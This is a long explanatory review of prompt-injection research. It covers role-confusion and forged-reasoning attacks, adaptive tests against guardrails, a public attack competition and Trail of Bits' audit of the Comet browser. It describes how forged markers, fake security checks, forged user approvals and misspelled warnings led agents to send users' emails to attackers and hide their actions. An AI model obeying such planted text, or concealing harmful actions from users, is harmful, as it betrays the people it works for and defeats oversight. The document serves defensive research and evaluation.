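A plain statement about who wrote the text also changed the scores. The researchers placed the same command in 212 templates, some of which attributed it to the user. The templates that did so made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score. Some of them used chat markers, which a filter could remove, but others used ordinary sentences, which no filter for control sequences would catch.

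### Attacks that imitate the model's reasoning

The researchers then tested whether an attacker could exploit this. They gave an agent a command line and a file of credentials and asked it to summarise a web page. Each of 100 pages came in two versions, one with an ordinary injected instruction to upload the file, and one that added text imitating the model's own reasoning. The researchers counted any attempt to upload the file as a successful attack, even if the upload failed. The ordinary injection worked 0% to 2% of the time on most of the OpenAI models they tested, but 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b. With the imitated reasoning, the rate was 56% to 70% on every model.

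A chat test with 313 harmful requests helped separate the effect of the imitation's style from that of its argument. When another model reworded each imitation to keep its argument but remove its style, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Changing a single two-word phrase lowered the success rate by 19%. The quality of the argument made little difference, since absurd justifications worked about as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%). The models seem to have treated the text as a conclusion from their own earlier reasoning.

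HiddenLayer's testers used forged reasoning tags against OpenClaw. These results suggest that the wording inside such tags may account for much of the attack's effect. If so, a filter that removed the tags would leave most of the attack intact.

Warning the models did not help much either. In a later chat test, the researchers added a system message telling the model to look out for forged reasoning. The attack's success rate stayed at 96% on gpt-oss-20b and fell by about five percentage points on two other models. The models often mentioned the warning in their reasoning but then failed to recognise the forgery.

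Role confusion can also occur without an attacker. According to Ye and colleagues, Claude sometimes writes text that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as a real one. This could defeat a guardrail that relies on the user's approval in the chat, because the model might write the approval itself. A separate approval dialog enforced by code would avoid this problem.

In the final experiment, the researchers reused the 212 templates in 1,000 attempts to get an agent running gpt-oss-20b to send out a file. They grouped the attempts by the user score of the command, measured before the model responded. The success rate rose from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest. The score remained a strong predictor of success after they accounted for the role each template claimed. In their regression, an increase of 10 percentage points in the user score multiplied the odds of success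 by about 1.8.

### From correlation to cause

The score might predict success but play no part in causing it, much as a thermometer can show who is ill. Mogford, who tests AI systems professionally by attacking them, made this comparison after repeating the experiments on gpt-oss-20b with 16 harmful questions and one consumer graphics card. Mogford reproduced the main effects, though some differed in size.

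Mogford then changed the model's hidden states without changing the text. Pushing them along the probe's reasoning direction changed the probe's score but had little effect on the attack. Pushing them along a direction chosen specifically to make the model comply or refuse also had little effect, so the method was probably too weak to show whether the attack depends on the role signal. When Mogford copied hidden states from a reworded forgery into a run with the original forgery, the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 25%. A random change of the same size lowered it just as much, so the drop could not be attributed to the role signal.

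Two other results made Mogford doubt that role confusion was the cause. About 95% of the difference between the original and reworded forgeries lay outside the directions the probe reads. The score also no longer predicted which forgeries succeeded when they were written in the same style.

One of the paper's authors replied that the probe measures role confusion but that its direction does not control the model. The causal claim rests on an argument that economists use when they cannot manipulate a cause directly. In the template experiment, changing only the text around the command changed both the user score and the success rate. Success could not have caused the score, because the score was measured before the model responded. The author argued that any hidden third factor would be hard to distinguish from role itself, because it would have to respond to both real role tags and false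 claims about the role, and also affect compliance.

This argument assumes that the template affects the attack only through the perceived role. A template could also make the command stand out, or make it look less like attacks the model has learned to refuse. If the templates that raise the user score also tend to have these effects, the score would predict success even if role perception contributed little. The author acknowledged that the rewording experiment is even harder to interpret because rewording changes many features at once.

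This dispute matters little to someone designing a filter. The researchers changed the success rate by changing ordinary wording, so a filter that looks only for control sequences will miss wording that affects whether an attack succeeds, whatever happens inside the model. The cause matters more to a developer who hopes to fix the problem by correcting how the model recognises who is speaking.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, tried something close to that repair on small models from 2024. They trained a probe to distinguish text the model should obey from text it should only process. The probe scored 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even when the formatting was misleading. Yet adjusting the hidden states along this general role direction hardly affected real attack runs. On Llama-3.1-8B, attack success went from 32.5% to 31.6%. A direction calculated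 from earlier successful and failed attacks in the same environment reduced attack success to 19.5%, but such directions transferred poorly to other sources of text, and a fixed one did not protect against attacks that adapted.

The role direction seems to control behaviour, but it probably carries other information besides role. In one test, they copied only this part of the hidden state from a request for the weather into a request for a calculation. When they did this at certain later layers, Qwen-2.5-7B switched tools 82% to 98% of the time. Both requests were genuine instructions from a user, so a direction that carried only role should have had little to transfer.

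### Tests on newer models

The probe results come from four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Probes need access to a model's hidden states, so only the company that runs a closed model such as GPT-5 can repeat the experiment on it. Outsiders can see only that imitated reasoning works on closed models, which fits the theory but does not confirm the mechanism.

The attack results are also becoming outdated. Ye and colleagues report that leading closed models can now mostly resist forged reasoning. The models seem to do so by learning to discount reasoning that does not sound like their own, so a better imitation of their style might still work. This defence could also make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it will do, because a model that second-guesses its own reasoning may stop acting on it.

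In October 2026, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues published *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, which tested much newer models. Their attacks imitated the wording of a user's message and the layout of a conversation, including written-out role markers. To separate role confusion from a model's willingness to do harm, they compared the attacks with a control in which the real user made the same request. The tasks came from AgentDojo, the benchmark that Nasr and colleagues also used.

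| Model | Carried out when the user asked | Carried out when a tool result contained it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

Four of the six models treated the planted request almost exactly like one from the user. In a second set of tests with harmless tasks, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%).

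These attackers had an advantage because the tool results contained their text exactly as written. AgentDojo normally converts tool results to a format that escapes some characters. With that format, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Claude Opus 5. When Edelman and colleagues switched to JSON, another escaped format, and adjusted the attack, planted requests worked about 83% as often as the user's own on both models. Escaping can stop a particular attack, but the protection may depend on small details of the format.

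The tests also suggest that style does not always outweigh everything else. Edelman and colleagues gave models some conversations with misleading content but no forged markers, and others with forged markers around random web text, then asked who had sent a particular passage. Forged markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content rarely did. GPT-5.4 had the opposite tendency. An agent framework that lets users choose the model needs protection against both, so filtering control sequences is still worthwhile, though it addresses only part of the problem.

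*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) compared identical forged markers encoded either as reserved tokens or as ordinary ones, a choice the defender makes. According to Edelman and colleagues, it found the attack less effective with ordinary tokens on several families of open models. Edelman and colleagues used only ordinary tokens in their own tests, and their attacks still succeeded.

### Why training does not produce the safe rule

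In principle, a model can easily recognise who is speaking by finding the last genuine boundary token and reading the role that follows it. An attacker who can write only text cannot produce that token on a correctly configured server. Edelman and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a transformer (the usual design for a language model) needs only two layers to follow this rule, whatever text the attacker inserts. Willison (2026) took the role confusion paper as confirmation that models cannot separate their privileged text from untrusted input. Given this proof, that claim is too strong for language models in general.

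The proof also helps to explain why models do not learn to ignore forged markers. In the construction, a setting η controls how much attention these markers receive, from 0, where the model ignores them, to 1, where it treats them like real ones. If a conversation contains no forged markers, η has no effect on the output, so training on such conversations does not favour the safe setting. Style poses the same problem because it almost always matches the true role in ordinary training data.

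Edelman and colleagues also trained a small two-layer model on artificial conversations. They began mostly with unmarked text, then added genuine boundary tokens, and finally trained the model against messages whose content imitated another role. Before the last step, the model identified the role by content and resisted forged markers that came without misleading content. Afterwards it relied on the markers, which were also unreliable, so it resisted misleading content but was fooled by forged markers. Newer commercial models may have come to resist many known injections in the same way, while remaining open to forgeries that combine false markers with misleading content. However, a two-layer model trained on an artificial task is weak evidence about models that large.

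A test on a larger open model, Qwen3.5-27B, gave similar results. Before training, both misleading content and forged markers fooled it completely. Training against one type of attack worked very well on unseen attacks of that type but hardly helped with the other. Training against misleading content raised the model's accuracy on a few types of forged marker to 36.2%, but did not improve its accuracy on markers in Qwen's own format.

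This is a reason to be cautious about improvements like those Guo and colleagues achieved with GPT-5-Mini, even though their tests included human attackers who could adapt. A developer who trains a model against one family of forgeries should test it on a different family before concluding that the model now recognises roles.

### Role probes as detectors

The framework always has a record of where each piece of text came from. If a probe shows that the model is treating part of a tool result as a user's message, the system can stop before the model acts. Ye and his co-authors raised this possibility but did not test it.

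Edelman and colleagues first asked the model who had sent each passage. This check worked until the attacker added an instruction on how to answer the question. Gemma 4 31B then attributed almost none of the injected passages to the wrong sender, so the check missed nearly all of them even though the attacks still worked. On Qwen3.5-27B, the check caught only 25%.

They then built a probe that does not depend on the model's answer. They trained it on whole conversations of random tokens, with no injections, rather than on single messages as with the original probes. It separated clean conversations from successful forgeries almost perfectly. At false alarm rates of up to 1%, it also did better than probes trained on realistic injections. A low false alarm rate matters because an agent may read hundreds of tool results a day, and users will soon switch off a detector that keeps interrupting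 them.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) had less success with role probes on newer Qwen and Gemma models. Its probes scored between 0.63 and 0.82 on the same scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It trained them on single documents, which is the older method, and measured how much untrusted text in a user message resembled a system message. The two results are therefore not directly comparable, but they suggest that how probes are trained matters a great deal.

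Even a perfect role probe would detect only attacks that depend on role confusion. It would miss an attack in which the model correctly recognises a web page as a web page but is still persuaded to follow its instructions. Only the organisation running the model can install a probe, so a framework such as OpenClaw could use one with a self-hosted model but would have to rely on the provider for a closed model. Some providers already do something similar. Edelman and colleagues note that Anthropic uses linear probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5.

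### Marking the role of every token

Another approach is to give the model a role signal that does not depend on text. A model normally starts by looking up each token's embedding, which is a list of numbers. Developers can add a second embedding for the role, so the input for a token x with role r becomes E(x) + R(r). The server sets r, so an attacker who can write only text cannot change it. The signal is also present at every token, whereas a tag at the start of a web page may be thousands of tokens away from the command the model is reading.

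Wu and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2024 and reported average gains in robust accuracy of up to 15.75% on one benchmark and 18.68% on another. Panickssery and Ackerman suggested a similar method in 2025. Other researchers have left gaps in the position numbers between messages to help the model tell where each one begins and ends. Su and colleagues went further in 2026 and split the roles into separate streams of text, which comes closest to the telephone companies' solution of moving signals to their own channel.

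According to Edelman and colleagues, all these projects reported better resistance to prompt injection, but none tested it against forged role markers. Attackers cannot forge a role embedding, but they cannot forge a genuine boundary token either, and models already give too little weight to those tokens. If style predicts the role throughout training, a model can keep relying on style and ignore the embedding. Developers would probably also have to train the model on many examples in which the style and the true role disagree, including examples with misleading wording and forged markers.

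## Attack competitions and adaptive tests of guardrails

An audit of one product can show that a guardrail fails, but it rarely shows how often, or whether a different guardrail would have done better. Two large studies provide some of this data. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that attacks adapted to each defence defeated nearly all of the twelve published defences they tested. By contrast, nearly all of the about 272,000 attacks collected in a 2026 public competition failed. The competition measured how often attacks succeeded against each of 13 models.

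### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A static test runs a fixed list of attack texts, often ones that worked on older models, and measures the share that succeed. A defence can pass by blocking what is on the list. In an adaptive test, the attacker uses the defence's response to each attempt to improve the next one.

Nasr and colleagues used three automated methods as well as human competitors. For most of the agent tests, they had a language model write new versions of an attack text. They ran the defended agent on each version, had a second model score the result from 1 to 10, and used the most promising attempts to guide the next round. They made at most 800 attempts per scenario. They gave the attacker plenty of computing power, as security researchers usually do, because any defence can look effective against a weak attacker.

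These are the results for agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro on the AgentDojo benchmark:

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
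| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. PromptGuard, Model Armor, Protect AI and PIGuard are injection classifiers. MELON runs the agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls, MELON attributes them to the untrusted text.

PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. PromptGuard barely reduced task completion but stopped very few attacks. The attacker's search received the classifiers' verdicts and confidence scores. A company that hosts its own classifier can keep the scores private, which would make the search harder.

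The results for GPT-5 Mini show how a static test can mislead. The fixed attack never succeeded against this model, with or without a guardrail, so a developer who tested a new guardrail on it would have recorded a 0% attack success rate even if the guardrail did nothing. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time against the undefended model.

Defences that train the model itself did no better. MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the adaptive search raised it to 96%. StruQ, which also relies on training, failed in every case tested. Data Sentinel checks whether a text stops a model from repeating a secret key. The attackers found texts that let the model repeat the key but still switched it to a different task, which it did with more than 80% accuracy. The other two defences, RPO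 and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop users from getting harmful answers, and they failed at least 96% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues left out agents that plan all their tool calls before reading any outside text. In most of the chosen scenarios, the attack was bound to fail against such an agent because a planted instruction arrives too late to add a step. These agents can't do tasks in which the next step depends on what they read, such as following the instructions in a bug report. The twelve results therefore provide little evidence about guardrails that restrict what an agent can do.

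More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences for a share of $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search tried, the search succeeded in 69%, the best individual in 75%, and the participants together in all of them. If a developer has tested a guardrail only with an automated attack, people will probably find more ways to break it.

Most individual submissions failed, however. Against MELON, the success rate ranged from 0% to 2.4%, depending on the model. Some rates were higher with a defence than without one. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, the rate was 9.3% without a defence and 23.8% with PromptGuard. A classifier that only blocks text is unlikely to make a model easier to attack, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how hard they tried.

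### What counted as a success in 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with sponsors including AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. After exact duplicates were removed, the data contained 271,588 attempts by 464 participants, and 8,648 of the attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

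The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools such as email, agents that write code, and agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard. In one, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. The attacker plants a message meant to make the agent mark an important deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary.

An attack normally succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and hid this from the user. A program checked whether the agent had taken the action. A language model then scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, with 7 as the pass mark. Concealment was always one of the criteria, and some scenarios also required the agent to give the user a false explanation.

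Gray Swan says every attack had to both carry out a harmful action and conceal it from the user, but only 32 of the 41 scenarios checked for both. Seven checked only the action and two only the reply. An attack counted as concealed if the agent's final reply did not reveal the harmful action, even if the action appeared in the log of tool calls. Dziemian and colleagues argue that few users could pick it out of a long log, which seems fair.

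This criterion makes the models look safer than they are, because a harmful action, such as sending an email to a stranger, can do damage even if the agent admits to it afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and passed the check on its reply in about 53% of those cases, which gives its overall rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 passed the check on its reply in only 24% of such cases, so its overall rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts.

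### Rates by model and scenario

Every model was vulnerable to some attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. OpenAI's models were also well below most of the others. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had a rate of 4.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. Gemini and Kimi have similar scores on a difficult science test, so general ability does not explain the gap. Dziemian and colleagues think training methods matter more.

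Participants found at least one successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main competition, and on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents with tools, 3.1% against agents that operate a screen, and 2.5% against coding agents.

Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, and its models performed best. But participants did not know which model they were attacking, so they could not have favored Anthropic's.

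The rates do not measure how likely a real web page is to trick a real agent. Participants could read the whole conversation and knew which tool call to aim for, which makes an attack easier, but they had only one turn to trick the agent. They also varied in skill, and about 50 people accounted for 88% of the activity. The organisers asked companies to switch off any classifiers around their models, so the rates apply to the models alone.

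Forged control sequences were common in the competition. About 57,000 attempts included fake delimiters or similar markup, and 4.0% of them succeeded. Forged reasoning, which had also been effective in the experiments on role confusion, succeeded slightly more often, at 4.3%. But most of the 27 types of attack had success rates between 3% and 4.3%, and a typical attempt combined about four of them. A filter that removed every forged marker would have left attackers with many methods that work nearly as well.

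Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against one model and tried them on others. Those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while those that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses can therefore prepare a text against a strong model and have a fair chance that it will work on the others.

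### Results for newer models

Model developers now publish injection test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, reported that attacks on a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without added safeguards and in 0.5% with them. The first figure is far above the 0.5% that the older Opus 4.5 scored in the competition, but rates from different tests are weak evidence of which model is safer.

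Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5, released in July, across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but also that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

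OpenAI tested its GPT-5.6 models with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the results from an August 2026 update. Attacks from the user succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests of instructions hidden in content that the agent reads, the average attack success rate was 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

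These models are clearly harder to attack than those of 2024. But three months after Opus 5 was released, Edelman and colleagues published role-confusion attacks that worked on it. They had designed the attacks around a particular weakness, which a developer's standard test may not check for.

### From one attempt to many

The results of the two large studies are compatible because the studies measure success differently. The competition's 0.5% is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and that total includes beginners' failed attempts. The figure of 90% and above in the adaptive tests is the share of scenarios in which the attacker eventually succeeded. A guardrail can stop 99 attempts in 100 and still fail in nearly every scenario if the attacker can keep trying.

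If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker would have an even chance after 139 attempts, or after eight against a model with a success rate of 8.5% per attempt.

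The formula can overstate an attacker's chance of success because attempts are not really independent. Some scenarios are much harder than others, so an attacker who has failed 100 times has probably picked a hard one. Suppose Claude Opus 4.5 cannot be broken in the 24 scenarios where nobody broke it, and participants spread their attempts evenly. The success rate per attempt in the other 13 would then be about 1.4%, and 200 attempts at a randomly chosen scenario would succeed about 33% of the time, instead of the 63% given by the formula.

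The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a separate benchmark that show the same pattern. The success rate of strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

The formula can also underestimate an attacker's chances, because attackers learn. In the competition, attacks that had worked once on a Claude or GPT model worked again at least half the time, so the 0.5% chance no longer applies to an attacker who has already succeeded. The adaptive search needed a median of only 13 attempts to find its first successful text against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers can also practise on their own copy of an agent and send the victim only the version that works.

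Across the competition, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with some faster stretches, possibly because attackers had discovered a good method. This trend averages over many people and scenarios, so a defender can't use it to estimate how quickly one determined attacker improves.

A long run of failed attacks does not prove that an agent is safe either. Willison (2026) discusses an email agent running Claude Opus 4.6 that resisted 6,000 attempts to extract its secrets, and still advises against using such agents where an injection could do irreversible damage. If the attempts were independent and typical, 6,000 failed attacks would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.05%, at the 95% confidence level. For zero successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, the limit is about 2.3% of scenarios. A new kind of attack could have a success rate above either limit.

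### Why most alarms are false

HiddenLayer advised frameworks to add an injection classifier, and many companies sell one. How useful it is depends partly on how rare attacks are. Let h be the share of documents that are hostile, d the share of hostile documents the classifier detects, and f the share of harmless ones it flags by mistake. The chance that an alarm is real is

P(hostile | alarm) = dh / (dh + f(1 − h))

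Suppose one document in 10,000 is hostile, and the classifier detects 90% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1%. In a million documents, it catches 90 of the 100 hostile ones and also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or 0.9%, are real.

For an agent that reads 300 documents a day, this means three false alarms a day and one real alarm about every five weeks. By then, the user may be ignoring the alarms. If the classifier silently withholds flagged documents instead, the agent loses three harmless documents a day, some of which it needs. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

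A much larger share of the same classifier's alarms would be real where attacks are common. If Mint Security's unsourced figure of 2.6% for hidden injections on Moltbook is right, about 71% of alarms there would be real. A framework could use a strict threshold for an open social network and a looser one for the user's own files.

Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms lets more attacks through, and those attacks are hard to distinguish from ordinary text. Many of the texts that got past the detectors in the study by Nasr and colleagues resembled routine office notices about logging or confirming something. A classifier that flagged all of them would also flag many genuine notices. The 90% detection rate in the example holds only for attacks like those used to measure it, and it falls to zero for a text that an attacker has revised until the classifier accepts it.

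### Classifiers as one layer

The best evidence in favour of classifiers comes from products where they are one of several protections. Anthropic tested its browser extension with an attacker that tried and combined known techniques, with 100 attempts per environment. The safeguards around the model, which include classifiers that scan untrusted content, reduced the success rate by a wide margin once Anthropic had improved them:

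| Model | Model alone | Older safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

For Opus 4.5, the older safeguards prevented about one in 20 of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the improved ones prevented more than four in five. The presence of a classifier is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe unless the classifier itself has been measured. Anthropic tested its own product, and the figures do not separate the effect of the classifiers from that of the other safeguards. But the attacker was adaptive, so these results are stronger evidence than a score on a fixed list of attacks.

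A classifier that misses some attacks can still be worthwhile, because the model may resist the ones that get through. If an attack has a 0.5% chance of succeeding against the model and a 10% chance of passing the classifier, and the two are independent, adding the classifier lowers the chance of success to 0.05%. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts falls from 63% to about 10%. In practice the layers are not independent, since an attacker can search for a text that gets past both. Nasr and colleagues did this even against several stacked detectors. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, which may be most of what an ordinary agent encounters.

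Persistent attackers can also get past a layered defence. VentureBeat reports that in tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

A classifier at least forces the attacker to make more attempts. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median number of attempts before the first success from 13 to 46. An operator who notices dozens of alarms from one source can block that source before an attack succeeds. This works only if the attacker practises on the operator's agent. Someone who can download the same classifier, or subscribe to the same service, can make the failed attempts elsewhere, and the operator will see only the one that passes.

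## Trail of Bits' audit of the Comet browser before launch

Comet is a web browser with a built-in AI assistant. Before releasing it in the summer of 2025, the AI company Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test the assistant's security. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, published in February 2026, describes how the testers built web pages that made the assistant send a user's Gmail messages to the testers' server. The tests took place in April 2025, so Perplexity had about three months to fix the flaws before the public release.

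Users can open the assistant in a sidebar on any page. It can read the page and the browsing history, and it can operate the browser much as a person would. Perplexity asked Trail of Bits to test these AI features. Trail of Bits says it worked closely with Perplexity's staff, but does not say how long the work took or whether its testers read Comet's source code, as Mint Security did with OpenClaw's.

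### A map of trust zones

The audit began with a threat model, a description of a system's parts, its possible attackers and the routes open to them. Trail of Bits (2025) calls its threat-modeling method TRAIL, short for Threat and Risk Analysis Informed Lifecycle. The auditors and the client list the components and draw a trust boundary wherever a security control governs, or should govern, a connection between two of them. Components that have the same boundaries form a trust zone.

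The auditors then pair each connection with the people who might abuse it, such as an outside attacker or a dishonest employee. For connections that cross a boundary, they write short scenarios describing what could go wrong. In a full engagement, they investigate these scenarios and turn them into findings, each with a severity, a short-term fix and a long-term fix. For example, in a 2022 audit of the networking software Linkerd, they found that anyone who learned the address of its dashboard could see detailed information about the system.

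The purpose is to find faults in the design, because a developer who repairs only individual bugs may keep receiving reports of the same problem. OpenClaw's marker filter went through several such repairs in spring 2026.

Comet's two main trust zones were the user's computer, which held the browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which ran the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching the history carried data between them. Cookies keep a user logged in to websites, so an assistant that controls the browser can open the user's email without a password. The map therefore showed a possible route for data theft even when every component worked as intended.

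To stop one website from taking another's data, browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which lets a script read data only from pages with the same protocol, host name and port number as its own. The policy restricts scripts, so it doesn't stop an AI assistant from reading one site and then writing to another. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, tested five browsers with AI agents and found unauthorised data transfers between sites both with and without an attack.

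### Five ways to reach the inbox

The testers tried different ways to cause the same harm. In every exploit, the user asked the assistant to summarize a page that the testers controlled, and the assistant sent the contents of the user's Gmail account to the testers' server. This made it clear when an attack had succeeded, and the result would be hard for Perplexity to dismiss as merely a strange summary.

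Trail of Bits groups its methods into four techniques: instructions for summarising the page, fake security mechanisms, fake system instructions and fake user requests. The testers combined them in five exploits.

| Exploit | What the page imitated | Special formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse check | A test that visitors must pass | None |
| Divided article | Directions for assembling and summarising a page | None |
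| Divided article with warning | The same directions and a system warning | Invented system header |
| Content validator | A security check required by a new system policy | Invented system header |
| Change of request | A message from the user, then directions for a summary | Invented user header |

The abuse check told the assistant to copy text from a second page to prove that it was not misusing the site. It also included privacy assurances and a threat of a temporary lockout. The assistant relied on the site's own claim that the request was safe.

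The divided article was less conspicuous because its instructions did not openly conflict with the user's request. According to the page, its text was in several parts, which the assistant had to fetch and join. The user wanted a summary, and these instructions looked like steps for producing one, so the instruction hierarchy might not exclude them.

In four of the exploits, the assistant opened an address on the testers' site, which redirected the browser to Gmail. The assistant then treated the inbox as more material to process. A guardrail that checked only the address the model requested would have missed the redirect.

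The content validator attack exploited the assistant's apparent respect for security procedures. The assistant submitted the emails to the testers' site, which replied that the content was safe. The change of request attack used two pages. The first contained a forged user message that sent the assistant to the second page and gave it permission to share personal data with the testers' site. The assistant then used this permission on the second page. An approval that exists only as text in the conversation is therefore a weak safeguard, because someone other than the user can write it.

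### Formatting, wording and spelling mistakes

Two of the five exploits used no special formatting. The other three used bracketed headers that the testers had made up, which fits Yeung's report that models also respond to invented markers. A filter that removed only the reserved control tokens of known models would have let all five through.

The divided article exploit worked both with and without the fake system warning header. Trail of Bits says that combining techniques often made them more effective, but it gives no success rates, so how much the header helped is unknown.

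The testers' first draft of the warning worked, but it contained accidental spelling mistakes. When they corrected these, the assistant recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it, so they concluded that the mistakes were necessary. They do not say how many times they tried each version, so chance may explain part of the difference. But a developer who had tested only the corrected version would have concluded that Comet's defences worked.

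Attacks that relied on plausible wording still worked on AI browsers after the audit. Horne (2026), in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*, reports that the security firm LayerX got all six tools it tested to leak data by presenting the request as part of a game, and that most of the vendors had not yet fixed the problem.

### The five recommendations

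Trail of Bits addresses its advice to any company that builds AI into a product:

- Map the system's trust boundaries and data flows before deployment.
- Treat system instructions, user input and outside content as separate levels of trust, with different validation rules.
- Build a library of injection techniques and test the system against it regularly.
- Give the agent only the permissions that its main function needs.
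- Validate, clean and monitor the text that reaches the AI, as with any other untrusted input.

Trail of Bits sells threat modelling, so it has a commercial interest in its first recommendation. The advice on separate levels of trust is the hardest to follow, because labels may not change how a model treats text, as the experiments on role confusion showed. Limiting permissions is more dependable, because an assistant that could read only the current page could not have opened Gmail, whatever instructions the page contained.

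However, Comet's main attraction is that it can act across websites, so its permissions would have to depend on the task. Wang and colleagues built a guardrail that labels data with the site it came from and passes the label on to anything the model writes using that data. The browser asks the user before the agent writes labelled data into a page from a different site. The guardrail prevented every violation in their benchmark and slowed the browser by about 2% to 6%. Some of the Comet exploits sent the emails inside a web address instead of entering them in a page, so a similar guardrail for Comet would also have to check addresses.

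### Perplexity's injection classifier

Trail of Bits refers readers to a company blog post and a research paper for Perplexity's response. The paper, *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), describes an injection classifier and the code around it. Developers flag every tool that can return untrusted content, including web pages, emails, calendar events and uploaded files. Whenever the agent uses a flagged tool, the classifier checks the raw output rather than another model's summary, which planted text could have influenced.

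If the classifier finds an injection, the system replaces the tool's output with a notice about it, so the hostile text doesn't reach the model's later steps. OpenClaw's phrase detector, by contrast, only wrote to a log. For uncertain cases, Zhang and colleagues propose a slower model with better reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues trained Perplexity's classifier on 11,039 synthetic web pages and tested it on another 3,680. It detected 84.1% of the injections, and 97.8% of the pages it flagged contained one. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.904, compared with 0.863 for the best general-purpose model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison favours the classifier because it had been trained on pages similar to those in the test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the other models would match or beat it after the same training.

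The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* overstates the detection rate as 91%. That figure is close to the classifier's balanced accuracy of 0.912, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless pages that pass. Combined with the actual detection rate, the balanced accuracy implies that the classifier flagged about 1.7% of harmless pages. The system splits very long pages into parts and blocks the whole page if it flags any part. If each part independently had a 1.7% chance of a false alarm, a harmless page split into ten parts would be blocked about 16% of the time.

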